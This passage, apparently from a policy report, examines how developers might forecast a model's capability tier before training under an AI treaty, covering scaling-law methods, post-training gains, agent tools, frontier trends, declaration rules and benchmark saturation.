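4. Extend that trend down to the handful of examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt.

In symbols, they fit

score = s + m × max(L* − L, 0), with L* = k(log n)^q + c

where L is the model's loss, L* the loss at which the ability appears, n the number of fine-tuning examples, and s the score from guessing. The remaining letters are constants. The first formula describes a flat line that turns upward once the loss drops below L*, and the second describes how that turning point moves with the number of examples.

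They fitted these formulas to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. How far ahead they could see depended on the task:

| Test | Compute ratio at which the prediction still worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, a ratio of 4 corresponds to about ten months of growth in frontier compute and a ratio of 1.9 to about five, so a developer working from last year's flagship model would be just beyond the method's range. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their results fall far short of the ratio of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for abilities already visible in small models. They also counted a prediction as correct if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. On the C4 formula from the previous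 section, an error of that size around a loss of 2.2 corresponds to roughly a four- to eightfold difference in compute, although many of their errors were much smaller.

The same method was also tried on APPS, a harder set of programming problems. The largest model in Meta's LLaMA 2 family, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent of them. The method forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion, but no larger LLaMA 2 model exists to test this. Fine-tuning may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. To forecast a dangerous ability this way, a developer would have to train a small model to have that ability.

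An approach that takes less compute is to run a model on a correct solution and record how well it predicts each token. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, observe that a model may fail a task but still give high probability to the crucial steps when given the earlier ones. They calculated 80 such measures, some of which give extra weight to rare words or to places where the model's predictions are uncertain. A combination of these measures ranked 18 existing models on six hard tests with an average rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss (1 would be a perfect ranking). Within a training run, the measures also predicted later scores over an 18-fold range of compute with about half the error of other methods.

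This could give a developer a trend to follow while every score is still zero. But following someone else's solution is easier than finding one, so the measure may rise well before the model can do the task alone. Converting the measure into a success rate still requires some models that succeed at least occasionally. For a treaty, someone would also have to write complete solutions to dangerous tasks and keep them secret.

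A third group of precursors lies inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and watched for an attention head that attends to the previous token. That head forms before the model learns to continue repeated patterns. The time it formed almost perfectly predicted when the ability would appear (a rank correlation of 0.977). The warning typically came about 15 percent of the training run in advance, which in a 100-day run would give inspectors about two weeks' notice.

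Howe's method also produced false alarms at first. In an artificial language where the same head was useful for another reason, the head formed in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the ability. Combining the head with other signs of the mechanism removed the false alarms. The method works only for abilities whose internal precursors researchers have already identified, and they have identified none for any Tier 3 ability.

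Even a good way of estimating a model's abilities can fail when training methods change. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether judges could estimate a new model's abilities by comparing its answers on old, easy benchmarks with those of earlier models. The estimates generally held up for models released about half a year later, but the judges underestimated the mathematical abilities of the reasoning models of early 2025, which had learned to work through problems at length before answering. The judges could read the new models' answers, whereas a developer filing a declaration before training would have had only the older models.

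## How far can later training and tools move a model from its declared tier?

Later training can multiply a model's score on a hard test with a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining. Tools and longer reasoning can raise the score further without changing the weights. Most of the forecasts described so far concern pretrained models, so a developer could predict the result of pretraining perfectly and still declare too low a tier for the finished system.

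| Change | What happens | New weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The model practices on tasks, and training rewards its successes | Yes |
| Distillation | The model trains on answers that a stronger model wrote | Yes |
| Longer reasoning | The model writes more before it answers, or makes many attempts | No |
| Tools and agent software | Other programs let the model run code, search, keep notes and retry | No |

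Anyone who can use the model may be able to make the last two changes, so what the system will be able to do does not depend only on the developer's plans.

### Predicting the gains from reinforcement learning

DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. That was 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). This stage taught the model to reason, but it would have added little to a declaration of total FLOP. The share has probably grown since, because OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between two generations of reasoning models, o1 and o3.

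Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a scaling law for this stage. They settled on an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the share it solved before. A is the ceiling it would reach with unlimited training, M is the compute that brings half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. B was about 1.7 in their largest run, which means a model has 24 percent of its total gain at half of M, 76 percent at twice M and 91 percent at four times M.

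That run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the earliest 1,500 GPU-hours, and extended it to the end. It predicted a ceiling of 64.5 percent, and a later fit to the whole run gave 65.5 percent. This 1-point difference was within the range of chance variation, since ceilings from three repeated smaller runs differed by up to about 2 points. The forecast depended heavily on the type of curve. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 100 percent, or at 74 percent if the fit began at 5,000 GPU-hours.

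These forecasts come too late for an advance declaration. They extrapolated to only twice the compute, using data from the first half of the same run, which cannot start until pretraining is over. Before pretraining, a developer would have to guess the ceiling, which depends on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised it by using a larger model and by increasing the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a basic version of their recipe, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Some methods that led early in training finished behind others, so a short trial can favor the wrong method.

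A forecast made earlier would have to connect the two stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* does this for chess, where models are small enough to train many times. The researchers ran reinforcement learning from 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, and fitted

score = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, C is the reinforcement learning compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f converts loss into a score at C_ref, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. Models with more pretraining data tended to have a larger g. Ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by final score, and the match was closer after more reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.93 at low compute and 0.99 at high.

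That is encouraging for declarations, because developers can forecast loss more accurately than other measures. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on math showed a similar pattern. But the models in each experiment all shared one recipe, and most runs were too short to reveal a ceiling. The formula has no ceiling, so its predictions must eventually be too high.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested curves with and without a ceiling on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Over those 200 steps, the two curves were often almost impossible to tell apart. After that, a model trained only on math stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while one trained on math and code leveled off. A developer could not have predicted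 which would happen from how well the curves fit the early results.

The forecasts were reliable on math tests but less so on coding and planning. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model trained on math and code had reached 36.7 percent by step 200. The fitted ceiling was 48.5 percent with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38 percent with compute measured in training steps. For a model near a tier threshold, the choice of unit could change the declared tier.

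*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extrapolated further, predicting results at up to 100 times the compute in two game environments, but the agents playing were not language models.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can improve a model more than reinforcement learning and is harder to detect under a treaty. Cheng and colleagues also trained the original Qwen model on about 40,000 math solutions from a larger model in the same family. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 14 to 63 percent, compared with 33 percent after reinforcement learning on math problems.

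This training took very little compute. The researchers trained for 117 steps with 512 solutions in each and a limit of 16,384 tokens per solution, so the model saw at most a billion tokens. By the usual formula, that is less than 10^20 FLOP, not counting the compute the larger model used to write the solutions. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets its post-training limit at more than 1,000 times that amount. A limit low enough to cover this experiment would also cover a great many harmless ones.

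The size of the gain is hard to predict. The same solutions raised Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 only from 26 to 31 percent. Both models also got worse at other tasks. Qwen's LiveCodeBench score fell from 29 to 19 percent, and its instruction-following score fell from 66 to 22. A distilled model can therefore look weaker on average but be much stronger in the one subject that decides its tier.

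Distillation has one advantage for a forecaster, because the stronger model already exists and testers can measure it. A cautious developer could assume that the new model will match the stronger one in whatever subject it is taught.

### More reasoning and more attempts

On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the pretrained Qwen model solved 20 percent in a single attempt. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 63 percent at least once, and a user who can check answers automatically needs only one correct attempt. Reinforcement learning on math raised the single-attempt score to only 26 percent, a much smaller gain than the one from repeated attempts.

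If reinforcement learning only makes a model choose its successful methods more often, the pretrained model's score over many attempts should be an upper limit on what that training can achieve, and forecasters could use it as a shortcut. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this idea. After reinforcement learning, the model they studied used an average of 2.7 distinct methods per question, down from 3.2.

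But the limit is not strict. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a method that the original model had not used in 16 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 percent to 51 after training on math, and to 67 after training on math and code. On hard puzzles in the chess study, reinforcement learning also brought out correct moves that the earlier model had given a probability below 5 percent. So although a high score over many attempts is a useful warning, a low score is only weak evidence that later training won't bring out an ability.

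The effect of longer reasoning can also follow a trend. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a formula to a model's error rate on a math competition and accurately predicts that rate for longer reasoning. The fit requires results from an existing model, so a developer declaring a future model would have to forecast the trend without them.

### Tools and agent software

Agent software runs a model in a loop. It carries out the model's commands, returns the results and lets the model try something else if a step fails. As in the earlier example of a ten-step attack, these retries can move a model from Tier 2 to Tier 3 without changing its weights.

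There is much less evidence on forecasting these gains. One difficulty is choosing a baseline, since almost any agent does better with more time. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If one copy of an agent gets ten times as many independent attempts at a task as another, and each keeps its best, the first is ten times as likely to have the better result. Independent attempts therefore add exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute. An agent is building on its earlier work if it gains more than this, and would do better to start afresh if it gains less.

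Treaty testers could use this measure to decide how long to let an agent run, but developers cannot use it to predict what a future model will do with software that doesn't exist yet.

Training can also raise or lower a model's skill with tools. After reinforcement learning on the same math problems, Gemma's score on a test of tool use rose from 43 to 53 percent, while Qwen's fell from 31 to 23 percent.

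### The highest scores at each level of compute

Instead of predicting each later stage, a forecaster can ask how well anyone's finished models have done from a given amount of pretraining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the 98th percentile, the score that only 2 percent of finished models exceed. They describe it with another S-curve:

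boundary = y₀ + h / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

where z is the logarithm of the base model's pretraining FLOP and the other letters are constants. The fitting method penalizes the curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a model's score as for passing the same distance above it. This pushes the curve up toward the best models without letting one extraordinary result decide its position.

The researchers used data on about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and 2,400 they tested themselves, all released between 2022 and 2026. To see whether the boundary lasted, they divided the models on the main leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to one period and compared it with models from the next.

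| Test | Estimated boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Some movement |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MuSR (reasoning in several steps) | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 42.4% | Stable |

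"Stable" means that the share of newer models at or below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. So as many as 4 percent of new models could exceed a stable boundary, twice the intended share. The measure does not show how far above the boundary these models are, although they matter most for a treaty.

Zhang and colleagues also compared time periods only over the range of compute that both covered. The method therefore suits a developer that trails the leaders and can look up what others have achieved with similar runs. It has not been shown to work for a run larger than any before it.

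For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end, and on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Longer pretraining may account for part of the rise, because these figures hold the number of parameters fixed but not the amount of pretraining data. A developer that relied on the early math results would still have badly underestimated what a later model of the same size could score.

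Later training also raises scores on some tests more than others. Pretrained models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on math and instruction-following. Hacking probably resembles math in this respect, because a computer can often check whether an attack worked and reward the model for it. If so, pretraining compute would be a poor predictor of one of the abilities that define Tier 3.

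### Do rules based on pretraining still work?

In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argued that such rules were about to become less effective. When capability came mainly from larger pretraining runs, regulators could watch a few companies with huge chip supplies and predict roughly what each run would produce. Caputo thought this period might be ending, partly because good training text was running short. If companies turned to reasoning and other methods instead, more of them could reach the frontier, and the size of a pretraining run would reveal less about how capable the model would be.

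Caputo applied the argument to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act counts the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo doubted that this wording would capture the real source of reasoning models' capability unless it was stretched considerably. The Act also regulates "models", while much of the risk may come from the systems and agents built around them.

The evidence from 2026 supports only part of this. Pretraining has not ended, and it still matters enough that Anthropic delayed it to get more time for security. The chess results and the four stable boundaries also suggest that pretraining is still a good guide to the finished model.

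However, compute has become a weaker guide to capability. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, matches its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Maverick was a year old, so the claimed gain exceeds the two- to sixfold yearly improvement that Bengio and colleagues cite. But Meta credits better architecture, optimization and data, none of which requires a move away from pretraining.

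Also counting post-training compute would help only a little. It would have added less than 4 percent to R1-Zero's total, and reasoning at the time of use adds no training compute. This strengthens the case for using compute only to decide who must file a declaration, especially where the tier depends on abilities that reinforcement learning can reward automatically.

### What to declare, and when to declare again

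A declared tier has a clear meaning only if the declaration also describes the finished system. It should state the planned later training, the tools and the elicitation, which is the effort that goes into bringing out the model's best performance in a test. An entry for an invented model might look like this:

| Item | Declared plan |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 200 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
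| Reinforcement learning | At most 6 × 10^24 FLOP, on math, programming and office tasks |
| Distillation | Solutions from the company's current flagship model |
| Reasoning | Up to 100,000 tokens per answer and 100 attempts per task |
| Tools | Web browser, command line, software that retries failed steps |
| Elicitation | Two months of work by a specialist team, including further training |
| Expected tier | Tier 2 under all these conditions |

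Declaring which subjects reinforcement learning will cover is as important as declaring its compute, because forecasts were least reliable for subjects outside the training. The declaration should assume the tools and number of attempts a capable attacker would use, even if the developer plans to sell a more limited product.

The treaty would also have to say when a run ends. Developers often go on training a model after releasing it, and one could otherwise keep a single declaration open for years. The chemical weapons rules offer a pattern, because a new purpose or a significant increase in production calls for a new declaration. For AI, any of these could count as a new run:

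- The developer resumes pretraining.
- Post-training compute will exceed twice the declared maximum.
- The model will learn from a model in a higher tier, whatever the compute.
- Training will cover a subject tied to a tier threshold, such as attacking software, that the declaration left out.

The factor of two is a judgment, with some support from the language-model studies by Khatri and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, where forecasts reached only two to three times the compute used to produce the data they were based on. The rules on distillation and subject matter exist because a small amount of training can have a large effect. A company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions would normally trigger none of the four rules.

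Adding tools or raising the reasoning limit involves no training, so it would not count as a new training run. But it would change the conditions on which the declared tier was based, so the developer should retest the system and amend the declaration if the tier has changed.

Developers can also improve a model without further training or new tools. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) describes building new models from the saved checkpoints of finished reinforcement learning runs. This raised one model's AIME score from 50.8 to 54.2 percent and its average over nine tests by 2 points. Even a gain this small could move a model over a threshold it had narrowly missed, and a rule based only on training compute would not account for it. A treaty could require developers to test any new weights made from a declared model before using them, even if no further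 training was involved.

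## Can a forecast score be turned into a tier?

A developer can turn a forecast score into a probability for each tier, but the most likely tier will often be wrong. Forecasts are most accurate for ordinary tests, while a treaty's tiers would depend on dangerous abilities. General scores partly predict those abilities, but at least one recent model was so far above the trend in hacking that it belonged in a different tier than the trend predicted.

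### The arithmetic near a boundary

Suppose a treaty body combines its tests into a single capability index, with Tier 2 starting at 60 and Tier 3 at 70. A developer forecasts that its next model will score 62, and its past errors have had a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, then

chance of scoring below b = Φ((b − m) / s)

where b is a boundary, m is the forecast, s is the standard deviation and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the boundary at 60, x is −0.4 and the chance of falling below it is about 35 percent. For the boundary at 70, x is 1.6 and the chance is about 95 percent. That leaves 60 percent for Tier 2 and 5 percent for Tier 3. A developer that names Tier 2 in cases like this will be wrong four times in ten, usually because the model is weaker than expected.

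| Forecast | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Chance that the likeliest tier is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 60 | 50% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| 62 | 35% | 60% | 5% | 40% |
| 65 | 16% | 68% | 16% | 32% |
| 75 | 0% | 16% | 84% | 16% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 2% |

The forecaster is equally skilled in every row. A forecast of 50 can be 9 points too low without changing the developer's duties, while a forecast of 60 has an even chance of being on the wrong side of the boundary. Even a forecast of 65, the midpoint of Tier 2, gives the wrong tier about one time in three, because the tier is only two standard deviations wide. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the same forecast would be right 99 percent of the time.

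A standard deviation of 5 points is realistic for familiar tests. If the errors follow a bell curve, this means an average miss of 4 points, which Bhagia and colleagues achieved on multiple-choice questions when they kept the recipe unchanged.

The calculation assumes that the developer's forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. If its models have usually beaten its forecasts by 3 points, it should start from 65 instead of 62, and the chance of Tier 3 triples to 16 percent. The calculation also assumes that errors are the same size all along the index. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units. Testers can still use such a measure to rank finished models and place them in tiers, but a developer whose past errors come from models that scored around 40 can't be sure its errors will be the same size at 65.

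### Does general ability predict dangerous ability?

Developers have plenty of data on how well their earlier models did at mathematics or reading comprehension, but much less on how well those models did at breaking into networks. It would therefore be convenient to forecast general ability and infer the danger from that.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) offers some support for this. It applies principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families. This method finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. Two more, which emphasized reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97 percent.

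The researchers then linked compute to these abilities, and the abilities to harder tasks:

S = u × log C + v

score = h / (1 + e^−(w·S + b))

S stands for a model's three general abilities, C is its training compute, and w·S is a weighted sum of the abilities. The constants u and v differ between model families because some families gain more ability from the same compute. The constants w, b and h depend only on the task, so a model's family no longer matters once S is known.

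Ruan and colleagues tested the second formula on two collections of agent tasks. They fitted it to all but the best tenth of the models and accurately predicted GPT-4's results from models that had done much worse. These predictions relied heavily on scores from a programming test. Other forecasts they published in May 2024 also proved accurate for models released over the following months.

Before training, however, a developer has no test scores to calculate S from. It has to use the first formula, and a new training recipe amounts to a new family with unknown values of u and v. The developer can estimate them by training small models with the recipe, but it then faces the earlier problem of extending a trend over a large compute ratio.

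A single general score can also hide differences between subjects. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. A treaty body that used the overall score to judge software engineering would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

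These differences may be growing. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. If hacking ability has accelerated for the same reason, a formula that links it to general ability in older models will underestimate it in newer ones.

Even a score for hacking may miss the kind of hacking that matters most. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations to help them secure their software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on short challenges that required breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text, and on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the simulations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities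 overhyped?* (2026) reports that the released version completed one simulation in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it. Tier 3 in the example covers models that carry out whole attacks by themselves, so the simulations would matter more than the challenges.

An imperfect link between the index and the danger adds to the forecaster's uncertainty. If the two errors are independent, then

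total standard deviation = √(s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ comes from forecasting the index and s₂ from inferring the dangerous ability. If both are 5 points, the total is about 7. For the model with a forecast of 62, the chance of Tier 3 rises from 5 to 13 percent.

A developer could instead forecast each dangerous ability separately, much as companies already assess finished models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But if the most dangerous ability decides the tier, the forecast for the whole model can be higher than the forecast for any single ability. Suppose a developer forecasts three abilities, and each has a 35 percent chance of being in Tier 1, 60 percent of Tier 2 and 5 percent of Tier 3. If the errors are independent, the model has only about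 a 4 percent chance of staying in Tier 1 and about a 14 percent chance of reaching Tier 3. If the errors always move together, the model's chances are the same as each ability's. The real chances are probably in between, since abilities tend to rise together but not perfectly.

### Apollo's forecasts for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few public attempts to forecast agents' scores well in advance. Apollo Research, a lab that studies dangerous behavior in AI models, took part. The paper compares six methods. Each starts from either a model's training compute or its release date, then predicts the score directly or first predicts one of two measures of general ability. These measures are the main combination of benchmark scores that Ruan and colleagues had found, and an Elo rating based on which of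 two models' answers users preferred.

The researchers tested the methods on 38 existing models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date, fitted each method to the older ones and used it to predict the scores of the best newer ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, weighted towards large misses.

| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
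|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the main combination of scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings because both were public for nearly all leading models. If that method's error of 9.5 points applied to the example index, a model forecast to score 62 would have a 42 percent chance of being in Tier 1, a 38 percent chance of being in Tier 2 and a 20 percent chance of being in Tier 3. Tier 1 would then be the most likely tier, even though a score of 62 is in Tier 2.

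SWE-bench Verified, one of the three tests the researchers forecast, asks an agent to fix real bugs in public software. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, which here means the agent software built around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33 percent of the bugs with the researchers' simple agent software, while the best public system built on it fixed 62 percent. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, about 55 percent with low elicitation and about 85 percent with high elicitation.

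The best score had reached about 75 percent by August 2025, according to a comment by Aaron Staley on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025). In November Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, which was still among the best published results in January. The high forecast was about 4 points too high, a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead. The low forecast was about 26 points below the best systems, but it was meant for agents that nobody had optimized. The choice of elicitation level changed the forecast by far more than the high forecast's error.

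The hacking forecast was less accurate. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, the high forecast was 66 percent for January 2026 and 90 percent around December 2026. The 95 percent interval for reaching 90 percent ran from April 2026 to April 2029. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored about as high as the test allows. That was roughly eight months before the central forecast and at the very start of the interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because few people had tried hard to bring out models' best performance on Cybench and the method did not account for models that reason at length.

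A wide enough forecast interval will usually contain the right answer but may be useless to a treaty. The third test, RE-Bench, covers AI research engineering, which is part of the Tier 3 definition. The central forecast was that models would match human experts on it in December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Forecasting the frontier and forecasting one model

Release dates work well as a starting point because they reflect both growing compute and better methods. But they predict the capability of the world's best model at a given time, while a developer has to declare the tier of its own next model. The frontier rises more smoothly than any single company's series of models, because when one company's training run falls short, another company usually sets the next record.

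METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of frontier capability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

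The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any individual model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to account for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is more than four months of progress. An error that affects every model equally would hardly change the trend, but it could put a model in the wrong tier if a treaty set the start of Tier 3 at 24 hours.

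The treaty would also need to state a success rate. GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to tdo's post. The position of the boundary matters too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A small gain in ability could therefore carry a model across that range. If a treaty put a boundary there, a slight error in forecasting a model's ability would become a large error in its forecast horizon.

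Experts have also found the frontier hard to predict less than a year ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is much closer to the first forecast than to the second. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks and tested only public models, but Cotra seems to have revised the forecast too far in response to one surprising result.

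A developer that used the date alone would also get odd results when its schedule changed. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would add about 30 percent to a date-based forecast of the next model's horizon. Some of that increase might be justified, since methods improve while a company waits, but most of the model's ability will come from a plan that the delay need not change.

Two models from 2026 came out above a trend, for different reasons. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and drew a straight line through the results since early 2025. The first model, Mythos Preview, was about seven months ahead of the line (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months) in exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Seven months is longer than the notice period for Tier 3 in the example,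 so governments that relied on the trend could still have been preparing for such a model when it already existed.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos was on trend for a model of its larger size, and that the break in the trend was the renewed ability to increase size. If so, Anthropic knew the most important fact about the model, its size, before training it, while an outsider with a chart of release dates did not. A developer could start from the frontier trend and adjust for how far its planned run departs from the usual size. It would still have to judge how much to adjust for hacking in particular.

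In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate but that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which it credited to more compute and organizational investment. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon a score of 53 on an outside index, compared with 30 for Google's previous model above the smaller Flash class, released more than seven months earlier. A newer Flash model had scored 41. If the index had tiers ten points wide, a rise of 23 points could skip a tier.

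However, Argon's score of 53 only matched GPT-6 Astra's, so anyone forecasting the frontier would have had no reason to be surprised. A forecast extrapolated from Google's last large model would have been far too low. A company behind the leaders should therefore allow for the possibility that its next model will catch up, especially if it plans a large increase in compute.

### When a test runs out of room

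All these methods need a test on which better models still get better scores. Cotra describes how quickly a test can stop meeting that requirement. METR's test included 19 tasks thought to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so too few hard tasks remained to measure its limit. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If Tier 3 began at 24 hours, testers could not have confidently placed the model in a tier even after training.

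Harder tests are expensive because someone has to time people doing the tasks. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR has since added much longer tasks, but a treaty body would have to keep adding and timing longer tasks for every dangerous ability.

Saturation also made it harder to see how good Mythos was. Many of the tests first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so the two models looked similar. Some comparisons also used an early checkpoint of Mythos that really was close to GPT-5.5. The gap became clear only with newer tests, and Epoch AI published its estimate in June, about two months after the release.

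The highest achievable score on a test can be well below 100 percent. In ExploitGym, one of the newer tests, models try to take control of software through 898 known flaws. Its designers estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of those flaws allow this, so Epoch AI treated 65 percent as the maximum. If a treaty set the Tier 3 boundary at a raw score of 70 percent, probably no model could reach it, and developers could forecast Tier 2 and always be right, however dangerous their models became. Negotiators would need to know the maximum score before choosing a boundary, and to replace the test before leading models approached that maximum.

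### Tiers that depend on judgment

Some abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software, have no adequate test, so experts have to weigh mixed evidence. After Mythos became available, the number of serious flaws found among 21 organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic's program provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was very good at finding flaws but that its advantage over earlier models was unclear. Two panels could reasonably disagree from this evidence about whether Mythos gave attackers enough new help to belong in a higher tier.

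The other half of the Tier 3 definition, doing most of the work of an AI research team, is even harder to judge. Models do well on research tasks with checkable answers and worse on those that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index.

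*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from general scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their companies. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's doubling rate, those gaps amount to about a year and a half of progress. Some of the difference may arise because tasks inside companies are messier, but a treaty concerned with real research would have to cover those tasks.

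Anthropic already has a threshold for AI research that depends partly on judgment. It applies if the company's progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. METR investigated with unusually deep access. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. METR also found that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

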